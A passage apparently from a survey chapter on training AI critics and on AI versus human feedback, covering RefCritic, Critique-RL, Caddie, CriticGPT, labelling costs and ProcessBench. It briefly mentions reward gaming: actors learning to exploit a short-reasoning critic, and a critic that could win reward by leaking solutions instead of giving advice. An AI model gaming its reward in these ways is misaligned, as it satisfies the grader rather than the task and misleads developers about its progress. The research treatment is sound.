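This made critiques useful for training the actor too. In plain self-training, the actor solves each training problem several times, and developers fine-tune it on the solutions that reach the correct answer. Because the actor rarely solves hard problems, the training data skews further toward easy ones with each round. When the actor got a problem wrong, Xi and colleagues had the critic write several critiques and the actor revise its solution, then added the correct revisions to the training data. They used the answer key to choose which solutions to critique, so the critic could not spoil a correct one.

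After three rounds, the actor trained with critiques scored 75.5% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH without the critic's help, while plain self-training reached 64.6% and 20.2%. Most of the advantage came from hard problems. The extra computation for critiques and revisions probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the method with critiques was still ahead (69.1% and 25.5%) when the actor sampled only three solutions per problem instead of ten. Using the critic at test time raised the scores by just 0.3 and 0.1 points, so the actor seems to have already learned most of what it could from this critic.

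### Judging an answer and giving useful advice

The AutoMathCritique critics learned by imitating GPT-4o. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that imitation can produce a critic that judges answers accurately but gives feedback that does little to improve them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques by a larger reasoning model and tested it on AIME25, the 2025 problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. The critic's share of correct verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the actor revised its answers using these critiques, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%.

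Tang and colleagues found that the critic often reached the right verdict through shallow or faulty reasoning, and often located an error without offering a concrete way to fix it. The critic's score of 80.6% is also less impressive than it looks, because the actor got about 86% of its attempts wrong. If the test kept that proportion, a critic that rejected every attempt would have scored higher.

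Judging and advising are separate skills because judging requires much less information. As with the cosine problem, a critic that knows the right answer can reject a wrong one without finding the mistake. To give useful advice, it has to find the mistake and explain it in a way the actor can use. Rewarding the critic only for correct verdicts doesn't directly train it to give better advice.

RefCritic therefore rewards both. Let $c$ be 1 if the actor's solution is correct and 0 if it is not, and let $\hat c$ be the critic's verdict. The actor writes $m$ revisions based on the critique, of which $k$ are correct, and the critic's reward is

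$$R = \mathbb{1}[\hat c = c] + \lambda \, \mathbb{1}[\hat c = c = 0] \, \frac{k}{m}.$$

The second term counts only when the critic has correctly rejected a wrong solution. With $\lambda = 1$ and eight revisions, a critic that does this earns 1.375 points if three revisions succeed and 1 point if none do. A wrong verdict earns 0. GRPO compares several critiques of the same solution, so the actor's chance of succeeding on a retry without help raises all their rewards equally and cancels out. Generating revisions takes a lot of compute, so Tang and colleagues trained for 600 steps on verdicts alone ($\lambda = 0$) before adding the revision reward for another 300.

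After the critic trained with the revision reward, one round of critique and revision raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on AIME25 from 14.4% to 21.2%. A reasoning model of the same size, with its own critic, improved from 49.1% to 56.3%. When the Qwen critic instead continued to train on verdicts alone, the actor reached 19.6%, so the revision reward added only 1.6 points, or about half a problem on a 30-problem test. On two other sets of competition problems, it added 1.3 and 2.1 points. The reasoning model's accuracy on those two sets fell slightly after the revision reward was introduced.

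Rewarding the critic for its verdicts evidently improved its advice as well, perhaps because it learned to examine solutions more thoroughly. The Qwen critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during reinforcement learning. The critic for the reasoning model had trained only on mathematics, but it also raised the actor's accuracy on programming problems from 51.0% to 54.1%, and on graduate-level science questions by only 0.6 points.

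In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the opposite case, in which the critic's reward depends only on the revision. To train a critic without critiques from a stronger model, they started the actor and the critic from the same small Qwen2.5 model and had a 3-billion-parameter model write the first example critiques. The method still needs problems with known answers.

Xi and colleagues first gave the critic 1 point whenever the actor's final answer was correct. This made the critic too conservative. It left correct answers alone but hardly improved at getting wrong ones fixed. They then gave it 1 point for turning a wrong answer right and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. This made the critic too aggressive, so the actor fixed more mistakes but also abandoned more correct answers. Under each reward, the critic got better at recognising either correct or incorrect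 solutions and worse at recognising the other kind.

Critique-RL avoids this by training the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns rewards only for correct verdicts. In the second, it also earns rewards for successful revisions, and a penalty keeps it close to its first-stage version. With 7-billion-parameter models, the actor scored 45.7% on MATH without a critic, 51.8% with a critic trained only by imitation, and 58.4% with the Critique-RL critic, whose verdicts were correct 85.2% of the time.

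Both stages contributed, but neither was essential. With 3-billion-parameter models, the full method reached 48.6%, compared with 47.6% without the first stage and 45.9% without the second. Xi and colleagues also tested the critics with verdicts supplied from an answer key, so the critics only had to give advice. The Critique-RL critic still led to better revisions than critics trained with other methods, which suggests that learning to judge answers also helped it give advice.

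### Does the critique help, or only the second attempt?

An actor with a critic gets two attempts at a problem, and a second attempt can help by itself. Suppose the actor solves a problem half the time. If a perfect judge sends back only the wrong answers, with no explanation, the actor's success rate rises from 50% to 75%. To show that the content of critiques matters, researchers also have to give a second attempt to the actor that has no critic.

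In the AutoMathCritique experiments, one comparison actor learned to revise its own solutions without critiques. It reached 60.1% on GSM8K and 24.2% on MATH. The actor with the 8B critic reached 63.3% and 24.3%, so the critiques added almost nothing on MATH when each actor gave a single revised answer. When each actor instead attempted every problem five times and gave its most common answer, accuracy on MATH was 30.7% with the critic and 26.1% without.

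Another option is to compare methods that use the same amount of computation. An answer, a critique and a revision take roughly as much as three answers, so the fair comparison is with an actor that writes three times as many solutions and takes a vote. In the Critique-RL experiments, Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter actor directly with reinforcement learning and let it vote among 12 solutions, which gave 56.8% on MATH. A single round of answer, critique and revision gave 58.4%, even though that actor hadn't had the extra training. SCoRe, a method that trains an actor to correct itself, reached 56.5%. The critiques therefore helped more than extra attempts did, but the margin over the best alternative was 1.6 points.

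In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared critiques with plain resampling. They trained an actor and a critic together, both starting from Qwen3-4B, on multi-step tasks. In WebShop, the actor must find and buy a product that fits a description, and in SciWorld it carries out simulated experiments. After a first attempt, the actor made eight new ones, either guided by critiques or starting afresh without any. The table shows how much the average reward changed from the first attempt.

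| Environment | Phase of training | Change without critiques | Change with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | early | +0.81 | +6.54 |
| WebShop | middle | +0.59 | +5.42 |
| WebShop | late | +0.23 | +7.54 |
| SciWorld | early | +0.32 | +2.82 |
| SciWorld | middle | +0.43 | +3.65 |
| SciWorld | late | +0.34 | +3.78 |

The critiques clearly improved the actor's behaviour. The gains without them were tiny, as expected, because the test averages the eight attempts and a new attempt by the same actor is on average no better than the last. The test doesn't show that critiques beat keeping the best of eight unguided attempts. The critic's prompt also contained the first attempt's official score and the scoring rules, which the unguided actor lacked, so part of the gain may come from passing this information on.

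A separate check supports the view that the advice itself mattered. Li and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each new attempt had resolved the problem named in the critique. It judged that about 75% had done so early in training, and 90% to 95% late in training. The critiques also became more specific. In WebShop, the share that gave only general guidance fell from 62% to 9%, while the share that pinpointed a specific error or decision rose from 13% to 42%.

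The critic had to be updated during training because the actor began to make different mistakes. When Li and colleagues kept the critic fixed while the actor trained, the actor's final score in SciWorld fell from 82.9 to 68.6, below the 79.1 it reached with ordinary GRPO and no critic. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the actor also did worse with a fixed critic than with none. In WebShop and a web research task, a fixed critic was still slightly to moderately better than none.

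The critic's reward also had to suit an improving actor. If the reward were simply the gain in score, going from 0.1 to 0.15 would count as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95, though the last few flaws are usually harder to find. Li and colleagues instead used

$$r = \ln\frac{1 - s_{\text{before}} + 0.1}{1 - s_{\text{after}} + 0.1},$$

which gives 0.05 for the first improvement and 0.29 for the second. Replacing this with the plain difference lowered the final scores by 3.3 points in WebShop and 4.3 in SciWorld. Training with the critic took 11% to 25% longer than ordinary GRPO, depending on the environment.

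### Advisors and coaches for agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools or acting in a simulated world, so it can use advice before it finishes. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, train a critic to give such advice with a method called Caddie. They stop the agent at a random step and sample 16 pieces of advice from the critic. The agent continues from that step with each piece, and the critic earns a reward when the agent then succeeds. Nobody has to label individual steps or write example critiques, and the agent's weights don't change. After training, the agent can ask the critic for advice up to three times per task, at points it chooses.

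The agent and the trained critic both started from Qwen3-4B. The table compares this critic with two that received only instructions, on ALFWorld and on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages.

| Critic | Success on MuSiQue | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, instructions only | 23.3% | 20.2% |
| Kimi K3, instructions only | 29.1% | 30.2% |
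| Qwen3-4B, trained with Caddie | 46.9% | 49.7% |

The trained critic helped far more than Kimi K3 did, even though Kimi K3 is a much stronger model. The retry problem is less of a concern in this comparison because the agent gets the advice during a single attempt. Training the agent itself on MuSiQue worked slightly better than giving it a critic, reaching 49.7% success. Adding a critic trained for that improved agent raised its success rate to 63.6%.

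The advice also helped agents that the critic hadn't trained with. On MuSiQue, it raised Kimi K3's success rate from 38.6% to 51.0%. Three larger agents gained only 0.8 to 6.2 points from the advice when they had to search Wikipedia instead of a small set of supplied passages. On an unfamiliar web research task, one version of the critic lowered the success rate of the larger agent Qwen3.8-27B from 48.8% to 44.5%.

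Polezhaev and colleagues found that the 4B agent on that task, which tended to stop before it had enough evidence, gained most from suggestions about what to search for. The 27B agent tended to keep searching after it had found the answer and gained most from advice to stop and reply. The agents chose when to ask for advice, so these findings are observational.

Caddie is unsuitable for self-contained mathematics problems, because the critic could earn the highest reward by solving the problem and telling the agent what to write. The RefCritic reward has the same flaw. Tang and colleagues filtered the critic's initial training data to remove critiques that might give away the solution, but the later reward for successful revisions doesn't penalise such critiques. In a task that requires searching or acting, the critic can't complete the task alone, so the reward gives it a stronger incentive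 to offer real advice.

In *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) train a coach model to turn an actor model's last attempt into short notes, which the actor reads before trying again. The coach earns a reward if the new attempt succeeds, and the actor's weights stay fixed. The coach and the actor start from the same model.

The benefit was largest in games whose instructions leave out some of the rules. In FrozenLake, where the player has to cross a grid without falling into holes, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 7.4% of first attempts. On a second attempt, it succeeded 36.5% of the time if it could reread its whole first attempt, 23.4% with notes from an untrained coach, and 65.4% with notes from a trained one. Training the coach made less difference in mathematics, where the problem states everything at the start. With Qwen3-8B, an untrained coach raised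 accuracy from 75.8% to 81.9%, and a trained one to 82.9%.

Some of the FrozenLake notes just listed the locations of the holes and the moves of a winning route, which is useless on any other map. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried rewarding the coach for the actor's success on different maps. The coach then wrote notes describing general rules and strategies, and these helped much more on maps that the coach hadn't seen.

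For mathematics, Chen and colleagues also compared coaching with letting the actor write a longer answer. With the limit doubled to about 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B scored 67.9% and Qwen3-4B scored 77.0%. With one coached retry, which can take about 41,000 tokens in total, they scored 67.8% and 78.7%. Coaching over ten attempts raised the scores to 71.0% and 82.6%, but it can use far more computation than one long answer, so these results don't show that coaching is more efficient.

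## Does AI feedback match human feedback, and what does it save?

For short summaries and everyday conversation, actors trained on AI feedback do about as well as actors trained on human feedback, and the AI labels cost roughly a tenth as much. The main evidence for both claims is an experiment that Lee and colleagues first published in 2023. Later studies suggest that AI feedback matches human feedback less reliably on other tasks, and that it saves less when the critic has to run throughout training.

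### The head-to-head experiment

Lee and colleagues changed little except the source of the labels. They started from public datasets of human comparisons between pairs of answers: 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and over 40,000 each of helpful and harmless replies in a conversation. The critic, PaLM 2 Large, labelled the same pairs. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the critic's labels, then used each one to train a copy of the actor, PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

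Three human raters judged each of about 2,000 sets of answers. For summaries and helpful replies, they ranked answers from several models to the same prompt. The table shows how often they preferred one actor to another. The baseline is the actor before reinforcement learning, and the corrected figures estimate how often raters would have preferred each actor if the answers had been the same length.

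| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected | Helpful replies | Helpful replies, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback over baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback over baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback over human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Before the length correction, none of the differences between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. To measure harmlessness, raters judged each reply separately, because many replies were equally safe. They considered 88% of replies harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% at baseline. The advantage of AI feedback in harmlessness was significant.

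Correcting for length matters because people tend to prefer longer summaries, and both trained actors wrote summaries more than 20% longer than the baseline's. The correction removes over half of the apparent improvement in summaries for both human and AI feedback. Length therefore inflates the measured benefit of the training, but it doesn't explain why the two methods perform about equally well.

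Direct scoring also did well with human raters. To save computation, Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the critic, so it was no larger than the actor. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, and the helpful replies 66% of the time. When the competing summaries came from an actor whose reward model had learned from the same critic's labels, raters preferred the direct-scoring summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after correction for length. Besides the problem of outdated reward models, Lee and colleagues suggest that this advantage arises because a reward model loses some of the critic's judgement when it imitates the critic.

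### What the 2023 results leave open

Lee and colleagues found that the critic's preferences on summaries matched human labels 78% of the time. An earlier study had estimated that people agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. The critic wasn't necessarily more reliable than a person, because the 78% covers only pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, which are probably easier, and is the best result from 11 versions of the prompt. With the best prompts, agreement was 69.1% on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness.

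Agreement with existing labels also did not reliably predict how good the actor would be. On harmless replies, the reward model trained on AI labels matched people's choices less often than the one trained on human labels (69.7% against 72.1%), yet it produced the safer actor. In another test, Lee and colleagues trained two summarization actors on AI labels generated with different prompts. Raters preferred the actor whose labels agreed more with people's, even though its reward model was less accurate.

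Combining human and AI labels did not help. An actor whose reward model had learned from both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% when the reward model had learned from human labels alone. The difference could be due to chance. The AI labels covered pairs that people had already compared, so they may have added little information. The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from using AI labels on many more pairs.

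The study's main weakness is its narrow scope. The models date from 2023, and a rater needed no special knowledge to judge two summaries of a Reddit post, with about 300 words to read in all. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

### Sending only some items to people

A more recent comparison found that AI feedback matched human feedback on summaries but not in conversation. In *RLTHF* (2025), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4o label the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, then trained actors on the labels with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each actor's answers with those of the same model before DPO. The table shows how often Claude chose the trained actor's answer.

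| Source of the labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with people labelling a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, with people labelling a selected 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

In dialogue, training on AI labels alone did not improve the actor. This conflicts with what Lee and colleagues found for helpful replies, but the two studies used different models and training methods, and in this one a model rather than people judged the outcome.

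The selected labels were much more useful than the random ones. To choose them, Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels, then measured how much higher it scored GPT-4o's preferred answer than the other answer in each pair. A large gap suggests that the label fits a clear pattern in the data. A small or negative gap means that the reward model fits the label poorly even after training on it, so the label is more likely to be wrong.

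The researchers replaced the AI labels on many of these doubtful pairs with human labels. They then trained a new reward model on the human labels, repeated to give them more weight, and the AI labels that seemed most reliable. After several rounds, they used the reward model to label the whole dataset. On dialogue, this raised agreement with human labels to 89.6%, from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels, using human labels for 6% of the pairs.

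The mixture even beat human labels alone. Xu and colleagues attribute this to leaving doubtful pairs out of the reward model's training data, since human labels also contain mistakes. A stricter test would have compared the mixture with a fully human dataset cleaned in the same way.

How people work also affects how useful their labels are. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with a reward model trained on a small, carefully checked dataset and added new preference pairs. The reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points when language models alone checked the new pairs, and by 2.3 points when people checked them.

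A separate experiment varied what the human annotators had to work with. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, hardly more than the language models had. Adding AI-written notes on what a good answer to each prompt needed brought the gain to 1.1 points, and a full protocol that also allowed search engines, code execution and help from AI models brought it to 3.2. The best human labels therefore came from people working with AI. Showing the AI labelers similar pairs that people had already judged also raised the score, by 0.9 points over unaided AI labelling. These are scores for reward models, so they don't measure how much an actor would improve.

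### Agreement with experts

For expert tasks, there is more evidence on whether critics agree with experts than on whether they train equally good actors. Researchers often measure this agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how frequently each uses each verdict. If both judges approve half of all answers and agree 80% of the time, kappa is 0.6. If both approve 90% of answers, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so agreeing 80% of the time gives a kappa slightly below zero.

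On several structured tasks, the critic agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other. *PRBench* (2025) asked critics and experts whether answers to professional questions met each criterion in a rubric. Two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reached an average kappa of 0.60 with the experts, who reached 0.59 with each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.54. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), critics and five experts made the same three kinds of judgement. The critics' kappa with individual experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88, similar to the range between pairs of experts.

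A critic's agreement with experts means less when the experts disagree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 critic and human experts compared ten pairs of research reports. The critic agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With so few pairs, the critic's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

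In medicine, results vary more by task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that critics often agreed moderately to strongly with experts, though agreement differed widely between tasks. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), GPT-4o agreed with experts on the correctness and relevance of clinical answers about as well as experts agreed with each other. The paper still recommends using it to supplement scarce experts rather than replace them.

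A critic with a respectable kappa can also have a consistent weakness. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), the critic DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached a kappa of 0.65 with medical experts. The experts focused on clinically or linguistically important errors, while the critic relied more on word overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors of context. Random disagreements partly cancel out over many training examples, but a consistent error like this one can shape what the actor learns.

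It also matters which people the critic is supposed to match. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had three physicians judge each of 7,034 pairs of medical answers that already had preference labels, mostly from ordinary users. Individual physicians agreed with the original labels only 60% to 64% of the time, so a critic that reproduced those labels would have disagreed with each physician on more than a third of the pairs. All three physicians made the same choice on only 55.2% of pairs, which works out at about 70% agreement between any two of them.

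### Correcting the critic with a few human labels

If a critic has a consistent bias, adding a few human labels to a large set of its labels barely reduces the bias in the combined data. Suppose the critic prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs, and people prefer the longer answer in 55% of 500 other pairs. Across all 10,500 pairs, the longer answer is still preferred 69.3% of the time.

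A better use of the human labels is to measure the bias. Suppose the critic also labels the 500 pairs and prefers the longer answer in 69% of them. It overstates the human preference by 14 points, and subtracting this from 70% gives an estimate of 56%. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{\text{AI}}_{N} - \left(\mathcal{L}^{\text{AI}}_{n} - \mathcal{L}^{\text{human}}_{n}\right).$$

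The first term is the loss on the $N$ pairs that only the critic has labelled. The bracket is the difference between the loss under AI labels and the loss under human labels on the $n$ pairs that have both. If the answers in the human-labelled pairs came from a different model, the method gives more weight to answers the current model would be likely to write. In experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, Xia and colleagues came close to the results of training on human labels alone.

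This correction removes the bias but adds noise, because it depends on a small number of human labels. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, calculate how far the noise can fall. Each label pushes the actor's parameters in some direction. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the pushes from the critic's label and the human label on the same pair. It follows from their result that, even with unlimited AI labels, an unbiased correction needs at least a fraction

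$$1 - \rho^2$$

of the human labels that training without a critic would need for the same precision. At a correlation of 0.7, this is 51%, so the critic saves about half of the human labels. At 0.9, it is 19%.

Frankel and colleagues save more by accepting some bias. Their method corrects only part of the critic's error, ideally the share

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n},$$

where $B$ is the size of the critic's bias and $S/n$ is the noise that a full correction would leave with $n$ human labels. If the two terms $B^2$ and $S/n$ are equal, the best choice is to correct half of the bias. With an accurate critic and few human labels, $a$ is close to 0 and the method mostly trusts the critic. As human labels accumulate, $a$ approaches 1. A developer doesn't know $B$ or $S$ in advance, so the method estimates suitable weights during training. With scarce human labels, it outperformed earlier ways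 of combining the two sources.

### The price of a label

Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of a summary label at 2023 prices. GPT-4 cost 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of input and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of output. The labelling prompt averaged 830 tokens and the critic's explanation 61, and the critic had to judge each pair in both orders. In cents, the cost per label was

$$2 \times \frac{830 \times 3 + 61 \times 6}{1000} \approx 5.7.$$

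The estimate for human labels uses the price of Google Cloud's annotation service, about 11 cents per 50 words. A post with two summaries averaged 304 words, which comes to 67 cents, nearly twelve times the cost of an AI label. Labeling all 92,000 comparisons would cost about $5,300 with AI and $62,000 with human annotators.

This is a rough estimate that leaves out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the critic. It also seems to count the prompt only once for each order of the responses, although the method sends the prompt to the critic again, with the explanation, to get the preference. If the developer pays for both readings, an AI label costs about 11 cents, or a sixth of the human price.

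Critics that reason at length cost more. In experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning critic wrote an average of 982 tokens before giving its score. An explanation of that length would raise the 2023 estimate from 5.7 to about 17 cents, a quarter of the human price. But the cost of an AI label is proportional to the price of tokens, so at a tenth of the 2023 prices this longer judgement would cost less than 2 cents.

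### The cost of running the critic during training

With direct scoring, the developer has to run the critic throughout training. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with at least 1,024 answers per step, so the critic graded more than 1.2 million answers in the longest runs. For canonical RLAIF, labelling the 92,000 pairs of summaries in both orders takes only 184,000 judgements.

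Training the actor took four machines with eight A100 GPUs each, and running the critic took another four. A full run lasted about 120 hours, so the critic used about 3,840 GPU-hours, as much as the actor. These critics had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, about the same as the actors, so a much larger critic would need more hardware or more time.

The critics also needed training to imitate a larger model's judgements. Based on the times Liu, Yu and colleagues report, this took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours per critic, though a developer can reuse a trained critic for several actors. A critic that writes shorter reasoning takes less compute to run, but versions that averaged 200 or 43 tokens agreed less with the larger model, and the actors learned to exploit the 43-token version more severely.

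Comparing answers in pairs takes even longer, at six times the training time. A full run would have taken around a month on the same hardware, and the researchers did not attempt larger experiments of this kind.

### The human work that remains

A method that trains on no human labels may still need them. Lee and colleagues chose their labelling prompts by comparing the critic's answers with human preferences on 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task. They could use existing datasets, but a developer with a new task would have to spend $2,000 to $2,700 to repeat the check at 67 cents per label, and more if the task required experts.

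The guidelines for those experts also take work. *Thomson* (2026) points out that if experts label inconsistently, a developer can't tell whether even a well-designed critic is reliable. Expert time is expensive, so the paper recommends checking the guidelines for common flaws before labelling starts.

In *ClinAlign*, a medical project, 111 physicians worked 632 hours in total at 24 dollars an hour, which cost 15,173 dollars. After the physicians had relabelled the 7,034 pairs, GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric for each one. One physician suggested changes and a second checked them, and the rubric went back for another round unless both agreed. About a quarter of the rubrics needed more than one round.

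That is about 2.16 dollars per pair, roughly three times the 2023 estimate for an ordinary human label, and it covers the rubric and the three new preference labels. At that price, however, the physicians together spent only about five and a half minutes on each pair. More careful checking or higher wages could easily multiply the cost.

By training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on this data, Lyu and colleagues raised its score on the hard portion of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%, slightly above the 20.8% of the much more capable GPT-5.1-Instant. To extend the physicians' work to more examples, they condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles with the physicians' help. GPT-5.1 then used these principles to write rubrics for another 16,872 medical questions, without a physician having to write or revise each one.

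## How accurate are the critic's judgements?

For summaries and conversation, researchers can only measure how often a critic's judgements match people's. Answers in mathematics and code can be clearly wrong, so researchers can also check whether the critic detects the errors.

A critic can fail in several ways. It can miss the sign error in the cosine solution and approve every step. It can report an error in a correct solution. It can reject the cosine solution but place the error in the second step, which is correct, and so reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. It can also miss the real mistake and raise only trivial complaints, which researchers call nitpicks, such as a missing degree sign.

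### False alarms and a better actor

Suppose a critic flags 90% of wrong answers and, by mistake, 10% of right ones. How far a developer should trust its flags depends on how often the actor is wrong. Here is what happens when it judges 1,000 answers:

| Actor's accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 69% |
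| 95% | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 32% |

The critic is equally good in both rows, but most of its objections to the better actor are mistaken. If the actor's accuracy is $a$, and the critic flags a share $d$ of wrong answers and a share $e$ of right ones, the share of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{d(1-a)}{d(1-a) + e\,a}.$$

With the 95% actor, $e$ would have to fall from 10% to about 2% to bring this share back to 69%. But the critic's approvals become more reliable. Of the answers it passes, 97.3% are right in the first case and 99.4% in the second.

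False alarms also cost time when a person has to check them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer at OpenAI and value each of its comments at

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

Suppose catching a real bug early saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes 20 more. If 69% of comments are correct, each saves 25 minutes on average, but if only 32% are correct, each loses about 4. Trębacz and colleagues therefore let their reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They consider an over-sensitive critic acceptable during training, where nobody has to read its comments. However, a false alarm during training still lowers the reward for correct code.

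### CriticGPT

In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review programs written by ChatGPT.

Contractors struggle to rate a critique when they don't know what is wrong with the code. The researchers therefore had them insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors could run an existing critic on the altered code, and were told to choose bugs that it missed at least once in three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the same program. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

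CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers did, and contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. They wrote shorter reviews than the models and sometimes didn't know the software library being used. McAleese and colleagues think some people could outperform the models, but the reviewers in this comparison were the contractors who actually produced ChatGPT's training data.

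The lead was smaller on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and a contractor had already spotted. This set favours people, since it contains only bugs that a person had found.

| Comparison on naturally occurring bugs | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT over human reviewers | 62.8% |
| Human reviewers with CriticGPT over human reviewers alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% |

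CriticGPT invented bugs and nitpicked less often than ChatGPT, but still much more often than people. In the human-model teams, a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit or add to them, and often deleted some. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques by people working alone.

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. CriticGPT's final version generated 28 candidate critiques and picked one using each one's reward-model score plus a bonus for every passage it commented on. A larger bonus led to critiques that caught more real bugs but also invented more false ones. The researchers didn't know which bonus size would be best for training an actor.

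OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they found a flaw that substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT found errors that people had overlooked, but about three quarters of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating, as one would expect when most of the answers are good.

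In one experiment, critiques from an early version of CriticGPT did not significantly help contractors pick the working program from a pair of solutions to a hard competition problem. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run either program. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find such pairs, while the critic got a single attempt at each.

The newer reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe can read the whole code repository and run programs. When they gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, so better information can reduce both kinds of error at once. Developers changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent and 53% of its comments on changes written by people. These percentages measure accuracy only roughly, because a developer may act on a nitpick or ignore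 a real bug.

### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench, the source of the cosine problem, tests whether a critic can find the earliest faulty step in a mathematical solution or recognise that every step is correct. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because the steps after it are hard to classify. If a solution wrongly finds that x = 2 and then correctly doubles it to 4, experts could reasonably disagree about whether the doubling is an error.

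Three experts had to agree on each label. If the first three disagreed, the researchers consulted up to two more and discarded the solution if there was still no agreement. This removed about 30% of the solutions, probably including some of the hardest to judge.

The score combines the critic's accuracy on faulty solutions, $A_f$, with its accuracy on correct ones, $A_c$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 A_f A_c}{A_f + A_c}.$$

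A critic that approves everything scores 0. One that accepts 90% of correct solutions but finds the error in only 40% of faulty ones scores 55, below the plain average of the two rates, 65. The scores below come from Zheng and colleagues and from Tang and colleagues, who trained the 14-billion-parameter RefCritic.

| Critic | Grade-school problems | Average of four difficulty levels |
|---|---|---|
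| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.7 | 49.7 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 75.9 | 68.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 71.5 |
| RefCritic, reasoning version (2025) | 86.3 | 77.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 87.9 |

Critics do worse on harder problems, which are the ones where the actor is most likely to need them. On ProcessBench's two Olympiad-level sets, GPT-4o fell to between 51 and 54, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini stayed above 82. Researchers still used ProcessBench in late 2026, but o1-mini's score was already high enough in 2024 to leave limited room to tell stronger critics apart. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) extends this kind of test to agents that use tools, measuring how many of an agent's steps the critic labels correctly and how often it finds the first harmful one.

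### Judging whole proofs

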